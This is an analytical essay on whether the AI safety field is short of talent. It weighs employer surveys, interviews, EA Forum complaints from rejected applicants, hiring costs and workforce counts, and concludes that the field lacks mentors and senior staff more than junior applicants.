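80,000 Hours has little confidence in the dollar figures. Leaders answered hard questions quickly, and in 2017 many of them answered one question backwards. In 2018, remembering the previous year's results may have influenced their answers. The question also left out what else the employees or the donors' money could have done. For someone deciding whether to apply, the biggest problem is that leaders were valuing people they had already found, tested and trained. Searching for the next person takes time and may fail, so the next hire could be worth much less.

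The survey answers also seemed not to match how the organisations hired. In *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on…*, 80,000 Hours responded to readers who had noticed that these organisations hired slowly and sometimes turned away people who looked qualified. The organisations had together hired roughly 30–50 people in the past year. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that the answers might be wrong. If they were right, the organisations must have been short of something that most applicants couldn't offer.

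### Four meanings of "talent-constrained"

In November 2018, Todd wrote *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'* for 80,000 Hours to clear up a growing confusion that he thought the organization had partly caused. He wrote that fields usually lack particular kinds of people rather than talent in general. One example is someone who can run the operations of a nonprofit with under 50 staff and also understands the long-term issues around AI. The more specific the need, the harder the post is to fill, so a talent gap may be evidence that most people *can't* easily help.

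A shortage also doesn't make the jobs easy to get. If employers typically accept 1–10% of applicants, one that is three times as keen to hire will still reject at least 70%. Shortages can also end quickly. Todd had recently seen employers get so many good applicants that they couldn't tell which were best, for jobs that would have been hard to fill a couple of years earlier. 80,000 Hours later added notes to its 2015 article and to the 2017 and 2018 surveys, warning that the article and surveys might mislead anyone who hadn't read these corrections.

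Recruiters, including MATS, still call the work "talent-constrained". They could mean at least four things by this, and different observations would confirm each one.

| What "talent-constrained" could mean | What would confirm it |
| --- | --- |
| Posts stay empty | An employer with money searches for months, offers competitive pay and finds nobody suitable |
| The best candidate is far better than the next | When first choices turn jobs down, the people hired instead achieve much less |
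| Employers would give up a lot of money for one hire | Employers pass up grants, or move senior staff from fundraising to recruiting |
| Too few people can lead others | Employers with money turn away good juniors, then hire several once a new supervisor arrives |

*Talent vs. funding constraints*, an explainer on the EA Forum, describes an organisation with $5 million a year that has been hiring for a year without finding anyone suitable. A second organisation has good candidates but can't afford them. The first seems to be a clear case of a post staying empty for lack of suitable candidates, but only if it offered enough pay. According to Effective Altruism Concepts, Vipul Naik has suggested that supposedly talent-constrained organisations may pay too little.

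Employers gave some reasons for not raising salaries. One told 80,000 Hours in 2017 that raising salaries by 50% might win over one more candidate in ten while increasing total costs by about 30%. Raises are expensive because existing staff will expect the same raise out of fairness. In 80,000 Hours' example, ten people earn the same salary and the employer raises it by 10% to attract an eleventh. The wage bill rises from 10 to 12.1 times the old salary, so hiring the newcomer costs more than twice the old salary. But an employer that really valued a junior hire at an extra $150,000 a year should still be willing to pay that.

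A field's best candidates can be far better than the rest even when it has no empty posts. For its review of careers in biomedical research, 80,000 Hours asked four professors how much annual funding an outstanding researcher was worth. According to Todd's 2015 article, the lowest answer was about £100,000 and two were in the millions. Yet many biomedical researchers can't get academic posts, because there isn't enough funding for them. If AI safety is similar, recruiters can truthfully say that the field badly needs talent, and most of the people they attract can still fail to get jobs.

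The early surveys are mainly evidence that employers would give up money for a hire, and they are rather weak evidence because no employer actually had to. Todd's 2018 article gives a related definition, under which an organisation is talent-constrained when someone who could take a reasonably important job there would typically contribute more to it by taking the job than by earning to give. Todd noted a problem with this definition. Suppose one organisation needs a chief operating officer and another needs a community organiser who would be equally useful. The second looks more talent-constrained, but only because community organisers can't earn as much elsewhere.

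If the shortage is of leaders, a good junior applicant may not relieve it at all. Our graduate could be talented, committed and willing to accept the salary, and the nonprofit could have the money to hire her, but there might be nobody to supervise her.

### Whom the field is short of now

Most of the recent evidence is about people who can lead. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders from organizations including AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies. He found that many talented juniors are entering the field, but technical groups have too few senior researchers to supervise them. Each senior researcher can mentor only a limited number of people well, even when there is money to hire more. Groups therefore become extremely selective and look for people who can work on their own from the start.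 Because they have little room for hiring mistakes, they rely above all on having worked with a candidate before or on a trusted colleague's recommendation.

This wasn't true everywhere. Some larger organisations had room for more people but couldn't hire them because of internal headcount limits, which more recruiting wouldn't change.

Interviewees also thought AI was making experience more valuable. Senior engineers notice and correct badly designed AI-written code, while juniors often accept code that someone later has to rewrite. Technical groups currently want people who can run experiments quickly within an existing line of research, but most interviewees expected people who can start new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI does more of the routine work.

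MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and few of the 23 worked in governance. Teichman reported his overall impressions without counting answers, so a reader can't tell how many of the 23 agreed on any point. MATS raises money to train people for these employers and asks for donations at the end of the report, so it has an interest in reporting shortages that training could fix. But its finding that juniors are plentiful is more credible, because it isn't especially convenient for an organisation that mostly trains juniors. The forecasts are harder to judge. When a commenter asked how well MATS's similar 2024 report had held up, MATS replied that it hadn't formally checked, but thought such predictions were right about the direction of change.

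BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* draws on conversations with more than ten hiring managers in research, policy and communications, but doesn't report how many gave each answer. The managers' main difficulty was finding people who could own and lead work independently and who cared deeply about AI risk. They didn't insist on years of experience in AI safety, and would consider people with excellent records on similar projects elsewhere. Most of these employers are small and can't match the salaries at big technology companies, so low pay may be part of the difficulty.

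BlueDot ends by recommending its own free 30-hour course, arguing that the biggest barrier for capable people is a lack of context. That may be right for an experienced engineering manager who knows little about AI safety. Our graduate could learn the same material from the course, but she still wouldn't have led a team.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026) gives the most detailed account of which roles are hard to fill. In late April 2026, Zurek collected all the posts and documents she could find from roughly the past three years, and added other conversations and five interviews with senior operations staff.

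| Role | What Zurek found | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Senior researchers | Too few to mentor the juniors coming in | MATS's interviews, supported by BlueDot's |
| Research managers | Particularly hard to find, though they needn't be great researchers | Mostly posts by MATS and its staff |
| Heads of operations | Scarce, and an organisation may be unable to grow without one | Interviews and unpublished data |
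| People with both policy and technical skills | In high demand, as are experienced political operators | Unpublished data; the fullest public source dates from 2023 |
| Grantmakers | Only 30–60 worldwide, too few to assess every promising project | Posts by current and former grantmakers |

For senior operations jobs, employers want people who are both experienced and committed to the mission, but they mostly find committed juniors or experienced people who don't share their aims. People with information security skills are also in short supply. In a recent analysis that Zurek cites, nearly half of the AI company posts on 80,000 Hours' job board required these skills. Very few programmes train people for this work.

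Zurek suspects that the field also lacks leaders and founders, but says she has no solid data. Respondents to Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey* expected leadership and strategy to be the most valuable skills to recruit for, but they were talking about effective altruism as a whole. The main sample was 25 people at one event, and a version sent to other organisations got only seven responses.

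Grantmaking may be the best example of a shortage in which one hire matters a lot. If 45 people give out $300 million a year, each is responsible for nearly $7 million. Opinions differ on whether our graduate could do this work. 80,000 Hours says that grantmakers often need to become experts in a field first. But Julian Hazell got his first full-time AI safety job at Coefficient Giving after graduate school, and Jake Mendel, who works there, says that even junior grantmakers can help develop its technical strategy. A grantmaker who had also started young told Zurek that hiring a promising young person is usually a better bet than hiring an experienced outsider, because commitment and initiative don't depend on experience.

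Zurek warns that her survey relies heavily on Coefficient Giving's grantmakers for the section on grantmaking, and on MATS and its co-director Ryan Kidd for nearly everything else. When she and Teichman agree about senior researchers, she is largely repeating his evidence. She had also been in AI safety for only four months, though she asked more experienced people to check her work. BlueDot's enquiry gives some separate support, but employers may well have told both training organisations what they would like to have rather than what they need.

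### Recruiting many people to find a few

Recruiters argue for recruiting widely, even for such specialised roles, because suitable people are rare and hard to identify from outside. Suppose one in 500 of the people a recruiter could reach would make a good research manager. If the recruiter reaches 500 people, there is a 63% chance that at least one is suitable. With 1,500 people, the chance is 95%, though on average only three of them are suitable.

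A more discouraging message would spare some of the 1,497 a wasted application, but it might also put off one of the three. Todd wrote in 2018 that people often rule themselves out of jobs too early, even when they would be a good fit. He was unsure whether 80,000 Hours should encourage applications more or less than it did. He recommended low-effort tests, such as talking to a few people or making one application, and keeping a good backup plan.

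Employers also have to recognise suitable applicants. Zurek points out that even the best selection methods predict job performance only moderately well. Research fellowships already reject nearly everyone who applies, and with thousands of applications per round, staff can spend very little time on each. They presumably reject some people the field is looking for. More applicants would make this problem worse unless the programmes also improved their selection. Zurek suggests that programmes share the details of promising people they rejected, or invite applicants whom other programmes narrowly rejected straight to the second round.

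The early surveys only partly support recruiting widely. Leaders thought that a better pool of applicants would help them more than extra money, but in 2017 and 2018 they said that reaching new people wasn't the movement's main bottleneck. They were more concerned with getting people already involved to work full-time on its priorities, and then with making them more effective. In 2018, 23 people said that the movement needed more government and policy experts, and nobody said that it needed more people who were extremely enthusiastic about existential risk. To fill the gaps that employers describe, recruiters should probably spend less time looking for enthusiastic people at universities and more time approaching experienced managers, officials and security specialists.

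The case for recruiting people instead of raising money also gets stronger as money becomes less scarce. Zurek cites a prediction market that gave Anthropic an 84% chance of going public before the end of March 2027. She thinks this would probably bring in far more money than the field is ready to manage. Our graduate's $50,000 a year would then matter less, and another good grantmaker or head of operations would matter more. But some projects would still be short of money. Coefficient Giving probably supplies well over half of all philanthropic funding for AI safety, and it won't fund some types of project at all. The graduate's donation could still make a real difference to one of those projects.

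Recruiters can also reply that many of tomorrow's supervisors can only come from today's juniors. MATS hopes to train people who can work more and more independently and eventually mentor others. Todd warned in 2018 that employers usually describe their needs for the next year, while someone building skills should think 5–20 years ahead. The strength of this reply depends on how quickly juniors become senior and how quickly AI changes the work. MATS's interviewees expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years. If our graduate started now and took five years to become a good supervisor, she would be ready in late 2031, so she needs to know who will be scarce then as well as today.

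## The case against recruiting by saying that talent is scarce

Some people who believed recruiters' claim that talent is scarce have spent months applying for jobs without getting one. Since 2019 they have been arguing about this on the EA Forum with employers and careers advisers. Most still think the problems they hoped to work on are important, but they object to how recruiters describe the jobs, who bears the burden of the search, how employers behave and whom they choose.

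### Three disputes on the EA Forum

*After one year of applying for EA jobs* (2019) is by a pseudonymous writer who had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and published eight papers while studying. The writer applied for 20 posts in existential risk, grantmaking and movement building, and got no offers, despite apparently reaching the final stage five times. The listed hours total 298, about seven and a half working weeks, and employers paid for some of that time in only four cases. The writer felt that the community had said it desperately needed people and then, 20 applications later, "we meant capable people. Not you." The post acknowledges that nobody literally said this. But the writer would have chosen applications more carefully and looked at other careers sooner if they had known how competitive the jobs were.

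One person's year doesn't show how common this was. Another applicant replied with a log of at least 101 hours spent on applications in 2018. Thirty of those hours went into applying to a research programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which offered this applicant a place. The original poster had spent 50 hours applying to the same programme and was not offered one.

A writer who was doing contract work for 80,000 Hours, and was about to join it, answered in a personal capacity. The writer said that most people's best options are outside effective altruist organisations, but that 80,000 Hours features jobs inside them more because it hears about those first. It had also started talking about talent gaps partly to correct the belief that effective altruism was all about earning to give. Some readers who had never believed that heard only the correction, and concluded that donating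 was a bad option for almost everyone. Todd's clarification of November 2018 came after the confusion had spread, and didn't help as much as 80,000 Hours might have hoped. The writer recommended that people look for the best option on their own, much shorter list instead of measuring themselves against one big list of the best careers. This is good advice for someone who has just been turned down, but the writer was also conceding that the message had misled people.

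The argument started again in July 2025 with Siobhan Ball's *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?*. Ball had applied for about 25 jobs since January, and said most of them had attracted 300–400 applicants. She thought that the movement already had plenty of committed, capable people, and that urging more of them to consider an "impactful" career could start to look like a pyramid scheme. She also thought employers were wasting money on long public searches when they could hire good people they already knew about.

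In *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, Nick (February 2026) asked why people with elite credentials struggle to find work on problems that are supposed to be neglected. He wondered why an organisation with money and hundreds of strong applicants doesn't create more jobs. He suspected that "neglected" described the problems, or the institutions working on them, but not the jobs.

### How crowded the jobs are

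The largest recent figure for a post in AI safety is 670 applications, which one organisation received for a special-projects role. It comes from interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people who run organisations or help them to hire. Ball knew of a job at Open Philanthropy that had attracted over 1,200 applications. These totals exaggerate the competition. A commenter told her that at least 800 of the 1,200 would have been automated or very low-effort applications with no chance. Some employers also attract fewer applicants; a member of 80,000 Hours' staff reported between 91 and 137 in each of the five hiring rounds she had run there.

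The number of applicants also depends on where an employer advertises. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports the movement, published data on 12 vacancies from 2021–22 in *Is it still hard to get a job in EA?* (2022). It received about 54 applications for each, and hired about 2% of applicants in its main rounds. CEA first said that its offer rate for a product manager was similar to the industry average, but deleted the sentence after a commenter pointed out that the technology companies in the comparison had made offers to roughly four times as large a share of applicants. One of CEA's managers replied that it had 52 applicants for that job and 113 for a similar one later, because the second advert had reached other job boards. The later job looked about twice as hard to get, although CEA's standards hadn't changed.

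Research fellowships, the usual way into technical AI safety, are even harder to get into. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek mentions unpublished research showing that many accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet she expects 2,000–2,500 people to complete one in 2026. Both figures can be right because people apply to several programmes. If 3% of applications succeeded, filling 2,250 places would take 75,000 applications. If each person applied to five programmes, there would be 15,000 applicants, and up to 15% of them could get a place.

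*2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), an account by one applicant, says that most people with full marks on the MATS programming test are still rejected. It puts the average applicant's score at 540 out of 600. The writer also knew people who had got in with 500 or even 480, since many mentors give the score little weight. Yet Zurek found that many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for. She thinks this may be because too few applicants meet the basic requirements, at least in governance.

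People who finish a fellowship then need a job. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 openings at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Only 6%, or about four jobs, were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had explicitly senior titles. Only 11 adverts gave a minimum number of years' experience, and the median minimum was four years.

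This sample is small because it includes only organisations whose job listings a program can read. It also relies mostly on job titles, about half of which don't indicate seniority. And a count of jobs on one day isn't comparable with a year's worth of fellows. If each job stays open for three months, the eight organisations would advertise about 16 early-career jobs a year. Even if the rest of the field offered ten times as many, most of the 2,000 or more fellows would have to find work elsewhere, such as in universities, government or AI companies.

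Recruiters can reply that having many junior people is compatible with the shortage of senior people that Teichman found. But the figures are hard to reconcile with telling a new graduate that people like her are scarce.

### What applicants hear

MATS still described the work as "talent-constrained" in the advert for its autumn 2026 fellowship, which closed ten days before that count of vacancies. Critics say readers will take this to mean there are jobs to fill.

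Conor Barnes, who manages 80,000 Hours' job board, replied to both Ball and Nick. He told Ball that even if the movement has enough talent, the problems it works on need more. This is true in the same way that a poor district can need doctors when its health ministry has no money to pay them. A medical student who moves there because of that need will still be unemployed. How much our graduate could add to AI safety depends on whether someone has the money and time to employ her, or whether she can find a way to work without that support.

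Barnes explained to Nick that applicants with great credentials often lack the skills or knowledge of the field that a job requires, and that organisations may not have enough managers to take on more people. Another commenter asked whether, in that case, the field needs more jobs before it needs more people. Barnes's two reasons explain the rejections, but they don't justify a recruiting message that leaves them both out.

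A third commenter compared the message to a vegan restaurant advertising its jackfruit tacos. Customers drive across town, the restaurant runs out after serving 50 of them, and the owner tells the rest that the tacos really are delicious. Those customers will be annoyed and may not come back. The commenter thought the restaurant should keep advertising but say that it had tacos only for the first 50 customers. Someone else added that applicants also have to explain their interest in slightly different words each time.

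The analogy is right about how a broken promise damages a reputation, but a restaurant can feed any 50 people. A closer comparison might be a hospital that needs a rare blood type. If it appeals for blood in general, it will turn most donors away, but if it names the type, people who know theirs can decide whether to go. Job applicants have more trouble deciding, because they often can't tell whether they are the type an employer needs.

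A former employee of METR, the nonprofit that tests AI systems, gave a different answer to people discouraged by rejection rates. After hearing from many people who wanted to work at METR, the employee offered to fly anyone out for an interview, whatever their work history, if they did well on one of the tests METR gives to AIs. Nobody took up the offer. The employee concluded that applicants should ignore rejection rates and look at what each job requires, since someone who takes the time to learn unusual skills may have good odds.

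That advice is probably right for technical work. But the offer is weak evidence of a shortage, because it doesn't show how many people could have passed. Some may have tried, failed and kept quiet, as the employee acknowledged. Others may not have wanted to spend days on a test that led only to an interview. It also doesn't help people in communications or operations, for whom no such test exists.

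Marais (2026), in *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, describes one of them. She is a freelance web designer. Two career advisers told her that the field needed her skills, although she rarely saw them on job boards. She had spent six months redesigning websites for two AI safety organisations unpaid, while treating her paid work as a side project. By June she had promising leads but no contract. A commenter replied that if demand for generalists (the field's term for people who do work other than research or policy) were truly huge, nobody would need to do months of free work to get a job. The commenter thought people should at least say "highly skilled generalists".

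### Who pays for the search

Applicants put more time into a popular vacancy than the employer does. The table gives an estimate of how much time they spent on the post that attracted 670 applications. Only the number of applications is an actual figure. The estimate assumes that half of the applications took almost no effort and that the employer used a fairly ordinary series of stages.

| Stage | People | Hours each | Total hours |
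| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Form and CV | 335 | 2 | 670 |
| Work test | 40 | 3 | 120 |
| Interviews and preparation | 15 | 4 | 60 |
| Two-day work trial | 3 | 16 | 48 |
| Total | | | 898 |

Together, the applicants spent about 22 working weeks, including 25 hours by the person who got the job. If nine tenths of the applications took no effort, the total falls to 362 hours, and if they all took effort, it rises to 1,568. The employer spends far less time on the first stage. Reviewers in the field reportedly take 30 seconds to five minutes per applicant, so reading all 670 applications would take 6 to 56 hours.

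It can still make sense for each person to apply. A commenter on Ball's post suggested comparing the value of applying with the cost. If our graduate has a 1% chance of a job that is worth $20,000 more to her than her current one, applying is worth $200, so she should do it if the first stage takes an hour that she values at $20. But her chance of getting the job comes almost entirely from reducing other applicants' chances. If 100 people make the same calculation, each is right to apply, but the employer still fills only one job, which it could perhaps have filled from the first ten. The other 90 applications benefit the world only if they lead to a better hire.

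A commenter in Nick's thread argued that if a tenth as many people applied, the best applicants usually wouldn't be noticeably worse, so employers could stop accepting applications after a certain number. Another commenter liked the idea and suggested a limit of 70.

Whether a cap would be worthwhile depends on how much people differ in ability. Suppose the employer takes only the first 67 applications instead of all 670, which saves applicants about 600 hours on forms. Suppose also that the employer's assessments are moderately accurate, with a correlation of 0.5 between scores and true ability. If ability follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20% of the average, the larger pool typically yields someone about 7% better. Over three years, or roughly 6,000 working hours, that is worth about 420 hours of work, less than the cap would save. If ability follows the log-normal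 distribution in which the runner-up does 75% as much as the best of 1,000, the larger pool yields someone about 50% better, which is worth 3,000 hours. The open search is then easily worthwhile, although the extra hours spent on forms come from applicants who are rejected.

A cap also disadvantages people who see the advert late. They will often have a full-time job or children, or no friends in the field to forward it to them.

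Employers can reduce the waste without limiting applications. *On failing to get EA jobs* (2024), by another rejected applicant, recommends a short first stage and longer ones only for those who pass it, because an hours-long questionnaire wastes the time of 90% of applicants if only 10% advance. CEA already hired roughly this way in 2021–22. Most of its application forms had two free-text questions, and it estimated that people who reached the first stage of its main rounds spent an average of 1.9 hours on everything after the form.

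Ball preferred to avoid most public searches, because she thought a full round might cost $20,000 and most communications or fundraising jobs don't need an exceptional person. She suggested hiring from lists of candidates who were nearly hired in earlier rounds, or from the directory of High Impact Professionals, which helps experienced people move into this kind of work. A commenter who works with animal charities replied that the wrong hire can cost three to five times as much as a hiring round. On those figures, hiring from a network saves money unless it raises the chance of a bad hire by more than 20 to 33 percentage points. But this calculation leaves out hires who are adequate but worse than the person a public search would have found, and neither Ball nor the commenter had good evidence about how often either method produces a bad hire.

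### Whether employers act as if people were scarce

During the covid pandemic, many technology companies hired quickly and trained people who weren't quite ready. Nick argued that this is how organisations act when something is really urgent. AI safety organisations warn of catastrophe within five or ten years, but wait for someone who can contribute immediately with little supervision. He asked why, if they have too few managers to take on more people, they aren't spending more on management and training.

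The interviews with experienced professionals partly support his description. One interviewee went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, longer than they would expect for a more senior job in another industry. Some employers said they would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person, but an empty post also means lost work. Over three years, someone hired eight months late works for 28 months instead of 36, and has to be 29% more productive than the person available at the start to achieve as much.

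Employers often believe that the difference is at least that large. In the 2024 survey by Rethink Priorities, respondents valued their first choice over their second by a median of $50,000 for a junior job and $225,000 for a senior one. One commenter on Ball's post cited these figures and added that the gap between the first choice and someone hired without a careful search could be much larger. Managers could also easily spend more than 60 extra hours a year on a slightly unsuitable employee.

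Another commenter doubted that employers can identify their best applicant so reliably. Even the SAT, a carefully designed American university entrance test with many questions, probably has too much random error to pick out the best reader in a large group of good students. Employers use fewer questions and mark the answers subjectively. If they repeated a hiring round five times and chose three or four different people, the winner of any one round probably wouldn't be far better than the runner-up.

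The same uncertainty can make employers cautious. One organisation in the interviews found that people with impressive operations experience did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obviously suitable background excelled. Hiring quickly from CVs would have been a mistake. This supports using trials, but it doesn't justify an eight-month hiring process.

Nick's comparison is also a little unfair to small organisations. A commenter in his thread noted that a company with nearly 50,000 employees, as Google had in 2013, can take more risks on each hire. At a nonprofit with eight staff, one bad hire makes up a ninth of the new workforce. Another commenter pointed out that an organisation can't hire people just because they want jobs. If each new employee costs more than they add, growth makes the organisation less effective.

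Neither reply answers Nick's question about managers. If a lack of supervision is the main obstacle, organisations that take their own deadlines seriously should be trying hard to remove it. A commenter on Marais's post suggested that, in the meantime, organisations could take less risk by offering outsiders short contracts for defined pieces of work, such as writing a communications strategy. The organisation would get something useful, and both sides would learn whether a permanent job made sense.

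### Whether insiders have an advantage

Organisations that say they lack experienced managers may be turning some away. A commenter in Nick's thread who had talked to many people in mid-career said that employers value experience inside effective altruism so highly that two years of it can count for more than much longer experience with more responsibility elsewhere. In the interviews, five people on the hiring side described questions about values, such as which events someone had attended, that tested familiarity with the community instead of professional ability. Three organisations said they had difficulty judging credentials from outside the community.

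Employers have reasons for wanting insiders. Someone who has spent years in the community is less likely to leave for a better-paid job and already knows who does what. Zurek thinks that even junior people who build up the field need deep knowledge of it. But some jobs don't need that knowledge. In an earlier round of interviews, the same researchers learned of an organisation that had hired a senior professional with no experience of AI safety to work with outside institutions. The new employee learned enough about the field within weeks and made the organisation much more efficient.

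The 18 professionals had an average of 15 years' experience, and at least three had left stable, well-paid jobs to try to enter the field. Seven reached a point where continuing felt unsustainable. Most of the 18 came to the researchers through an earlier article about how hard the field is to enter, so they may be unusually frustrated. The researchers also didn't separate the people who had found work from those still looking. The interviews are good evidence that these barriers exist, but they can't show what proportion of able outsiders fail to get past them.

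Money also determines who can keep trying. A parent of small children, who had a demanding job and no degree from a top college, wrote in Nick's thread that there was no point in applying if organisations could hire everyone they needed from among recent elite graduates, and asked whether that was the case. Months of volunteering, courses and conferences select for people who can afford them, and they aren't necessarily the people the field needs.

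Ball's remedy for wasted applications would make this problem worse. A hiring manager told her that personal networks reflect merit, but also bias and a preference for similar people, while anyone can enter an open round. Ball answered that she meant professional networks, in which people the employer trusts can vouch for a candidate's competence. But outsiders usually lack those contacts too, so an employer that hires only people it has heard of will never consider them, even though it will waste less of their time.

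### What an accurate message would say

Several of the replies to critics are based on a fear that honesty about the competition for jobs would put off the wrong people. The 80,000 Hours staff member who reported her applicant numbers said that some people, including many women and people from ethnic minorities, rule themselves out of jobs they could do well. A commenter in Nick's thread doubted there was any good way to tell people about the competition without losing the rare person a charity needs.

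This risk is real, but its size depends on how many suitable people there are and how many posts are open. Suppose three people who hear a message could do a particular job, and each has an independent one in three chance of being put off by a franker version. The chance of losing all three is 1 in 27. If there were only one suitable person, the chance of losing them would be one in three. If there were posts for all three, the field would lose one of them on average. So frankness does little harm when an employer has one ordinary vacancy, but more when it is looking for someone very unusual or has many places to fill.

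It is also hard to word a job advert well. Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, listed the difficulties in reply to Marais. Advertising for a "senior" person discourages talented young people. Asking for a "highly skilled generalist" mainly tests whether applicants are confident enough to call themselves one. Asking for people who can do a particular task has the same problem unless the task is very well defined, and asking for people who have already done it excludes those who could learn. Asking friends for recommendations works well but misses everyone outside his circle.

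Another commenter gave an example of wording that works. If an organisation advertises for a human resources manager to help it grow, he might apply. If the advert says the job involves setting pay and complying with employment law in several countries, he knows he lacks some of that experience and won't apply. He can decide by comparing the duties with what he has done, instead of relying on confidence. The METR employee's offer had the same advantage for technical work, since people could attempt the test before anyone judged their credentials.

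Employers could also publish how many people applied last time and how many reached each stage. If they separate serious applications from the rest, a large total is less likely to deter people. They could tell rejected applicants more as well. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* proposes tailoring rejection letters so that people who are a good fit learn what to do next. Zurek suggests telling applicants when they met the standard and missed out only because there wasn't room.

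An accurate advert for the safety nonprofit might say that it has one post and expects several hundred applications, perhaps half of them serious. The advert would describe two or three problems that the new researcher will have to solve without much supervision, and link to a one-hour sample task. It would encourage anyone who does well on the task to apply, whatever their degree or connections, and say that the nonprofit will pay for any longer test.

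A recruiter speaking for the whole field could say that the field badly needs people who can manage researchers, run organisations or judge grants, but has many more junior applicants than junior jobs. Some juniors will still be exceptional, so it is worth making a few applications to find out. Our graduate could act on that message by trying the sample task one evening and keeping the software company's offer open until she hears back.

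## How many people work in the field, and what one more adds

Recruiters say AI safety has too few people, while rejected applicants say there are too few places for them. To judge between these views, you need to know how many people already work in the field and how much one more would add. Several people have tried to count the workforce, but hardly anyone has measured what a new person adds.

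### The counts

Stephen McAleese has made the most detailed counts of people working on AI safety. In 2022 he estimated that about 300 were doing technical research and 100 were doing other work, such as policy. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, his estimates were about 600 and 500. He counts full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each work half time count as one.

McAleese lists organisations and guesses how many people at each work on AI safety, based on its staff page, LinkedIn and its published research. His technical list for 2025 has 67 active organisations with a total of 604 full-time equivalents. The largest are the UK's AI Security Institute, with 50, and Anthropic, with 40. More than half have five people or fewer.

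80,000 Hours also estimated a total of 400 for 2022, but its figure is only partly independent. Hilton averaged three estimates, one of which was a slightly adjusted version of McAleese's. The other two were about 350 and 680. The 350 came from AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in the field. It gives no end date for 6,172 of its 9,061 recorded positions, so a reader can't tell which of those people have since left.

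| Estimate | People | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| McAleese, 2022 | 400 | Technical and non-technical researchers |
| Hilton, 2022 | 400 (90% interval 200–1,000) | People working directly on existential risk from AI |
| McAleese, 2025 | 1,100 | People at AI safety organisations |
| Todd, undated | "thousands rather than tens of thousands" | Misaligned AI only |
| 80,000 Hours, 2026 | "only a few thousand" | The most important challenges from AI |

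The last figure is from 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, which Qureshi published in February 2026. Its summary doesn't explain how 80,000 Hours reached the number. Todd based his estimate on his knowledge of the organisations, and gave it in reply to a reader of his newsletter. He added that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster (a person with an exceptional record of predictions), but that these were unpublished.

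Nobody seems to have published a detailed count for 2026. The 80,000 Hours career guide *AI safety technical research* still cites the 2022 figure of 300 technical researchers as its reason for calling the field highly neglected.

Projecting McAleese's figures forward at the growth rates he fitted, 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for the rest, would give roughly 1,400 people in 2026. But his technical rate is probably too low, because he modelled every organisation as if it had always been its current size, which would inflate the counts for earlier years. His model gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year the company was founded. It puts the whole technical field at about 50 people in 2015, when a commenter who was around then remembered at most 30.

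Another commenter noticed that McAleese's revisions of past years always go up. In 2022 he estimated that fewer than 50 people had done technical AI safety research in 2016, but his newer model put the figure above 100. The commenter suggested that he keeps discovering people who have been in the field for years, and that the current number of technical staff might be 50–100% higher than his estimate of 600, or 900–1,200. McAleese agreed that he had added organisations, but said the change in his model also explained part of the revision, so the undercount may be smaller.

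### Who is missing and who shouldn't be there

A list of AI safety organisations leaves out people who do the same work elsewhere. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a group at Berkeley, pointed out that many academics work on AI safety without calling it that, and that McAleese's list omitted many Chinese groups. He also estimated that his own centre had 18 technical FTEs, compared with McAleese's 10. McAleese agreed that his list would miss, for example, someone who calls herself a language-model researcher but spends half her time on alignment.

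Company staff are even harder to count. McAleese included teams that work full time on safety or on interpretability, which is the study of what happens inside a model. He inferred their size from what the companies published. He acknowledged that many other employees might sometimes work on safety and could together add a lot. One commenter thought DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people, compared with 30 on the list.

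Other counts are too high. The non-technical list counts 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. Someone who works there replied that the centre studies a wide range of topics in AI ethics and the humanities, and that perhaps a quarter of the work is relevant to the risks from very advanced AI.

Estimates of the field's size depend most on whether they include support staff. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk* adds around 800 people in complementary roles to Hilton's 400, though it describes the 800 as highly uncertain. That brings the 2022 total to about 1,200, more than the 1,100 McAleese counted in 2025. McAleese's 2022 count covered researchers, but he says his 2025 figure is the number of people who work at AI safety organisations. Some of the growth from 400 to 1,100 therefore probably comes from counting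 different people.

These errors are less serious than they look for someone choosing between causes. Under the logarithmic rule, the amount one more person adds is inversely proportional to the number of people in the field. If the field has 3,000 people rather than 1,100, a newcomer therefore adds 37% as much as she thought. The difference is less than one point on 80,000 Hours' scale, where a lead of three points still counts as a close call. An error in the rule itself could matter much more.

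### When there aren't enough supervisors

The logarithmic rule gives every new arrival the same value, whoever they are. Suppose a field has 100 mentors who can each supervise four juniors, and 600 people want those 400 places. Another applicant wouldn't increase the number of juniors in the field, but another mentor would make room for four more.

Economists and aid agencies call this kind of limit absorptive capacity. For a field, it is the number of new people its organisations can supervise and use well in a given period. In the imaginary field it is 400 juniors. You can't tell from a headcount that this capacity has run out, because a field with 500 people at work has the same headcount whether 200 more are waiting or 50 desks are empty.

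The 601st applicant still adds a little, because she might be better than someone who would otherwise get a place. How much she adds depends on how much people differ in ability. The table uses the same assumptions about ability and selection as the earlier comparison of capped and open hiring rounds, and also assumes that people who don't get a place achieve nothing in the field. Its unit is the work of one average junior.

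| | Ability varies like height | Ability varies like income |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The 601st applicant | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| The 101st mentor | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| Mentor's value ÷ applicant's | about 60 | about 8 |

An extra applicant adds far more if ability is distributed like income, so a recruiter can reasonably keep looking for exceptional juniors in a full field. But even with that distribution, finding a mentor adds eight times as much as finding an extra applicant, not counting any research the mentor does herself.

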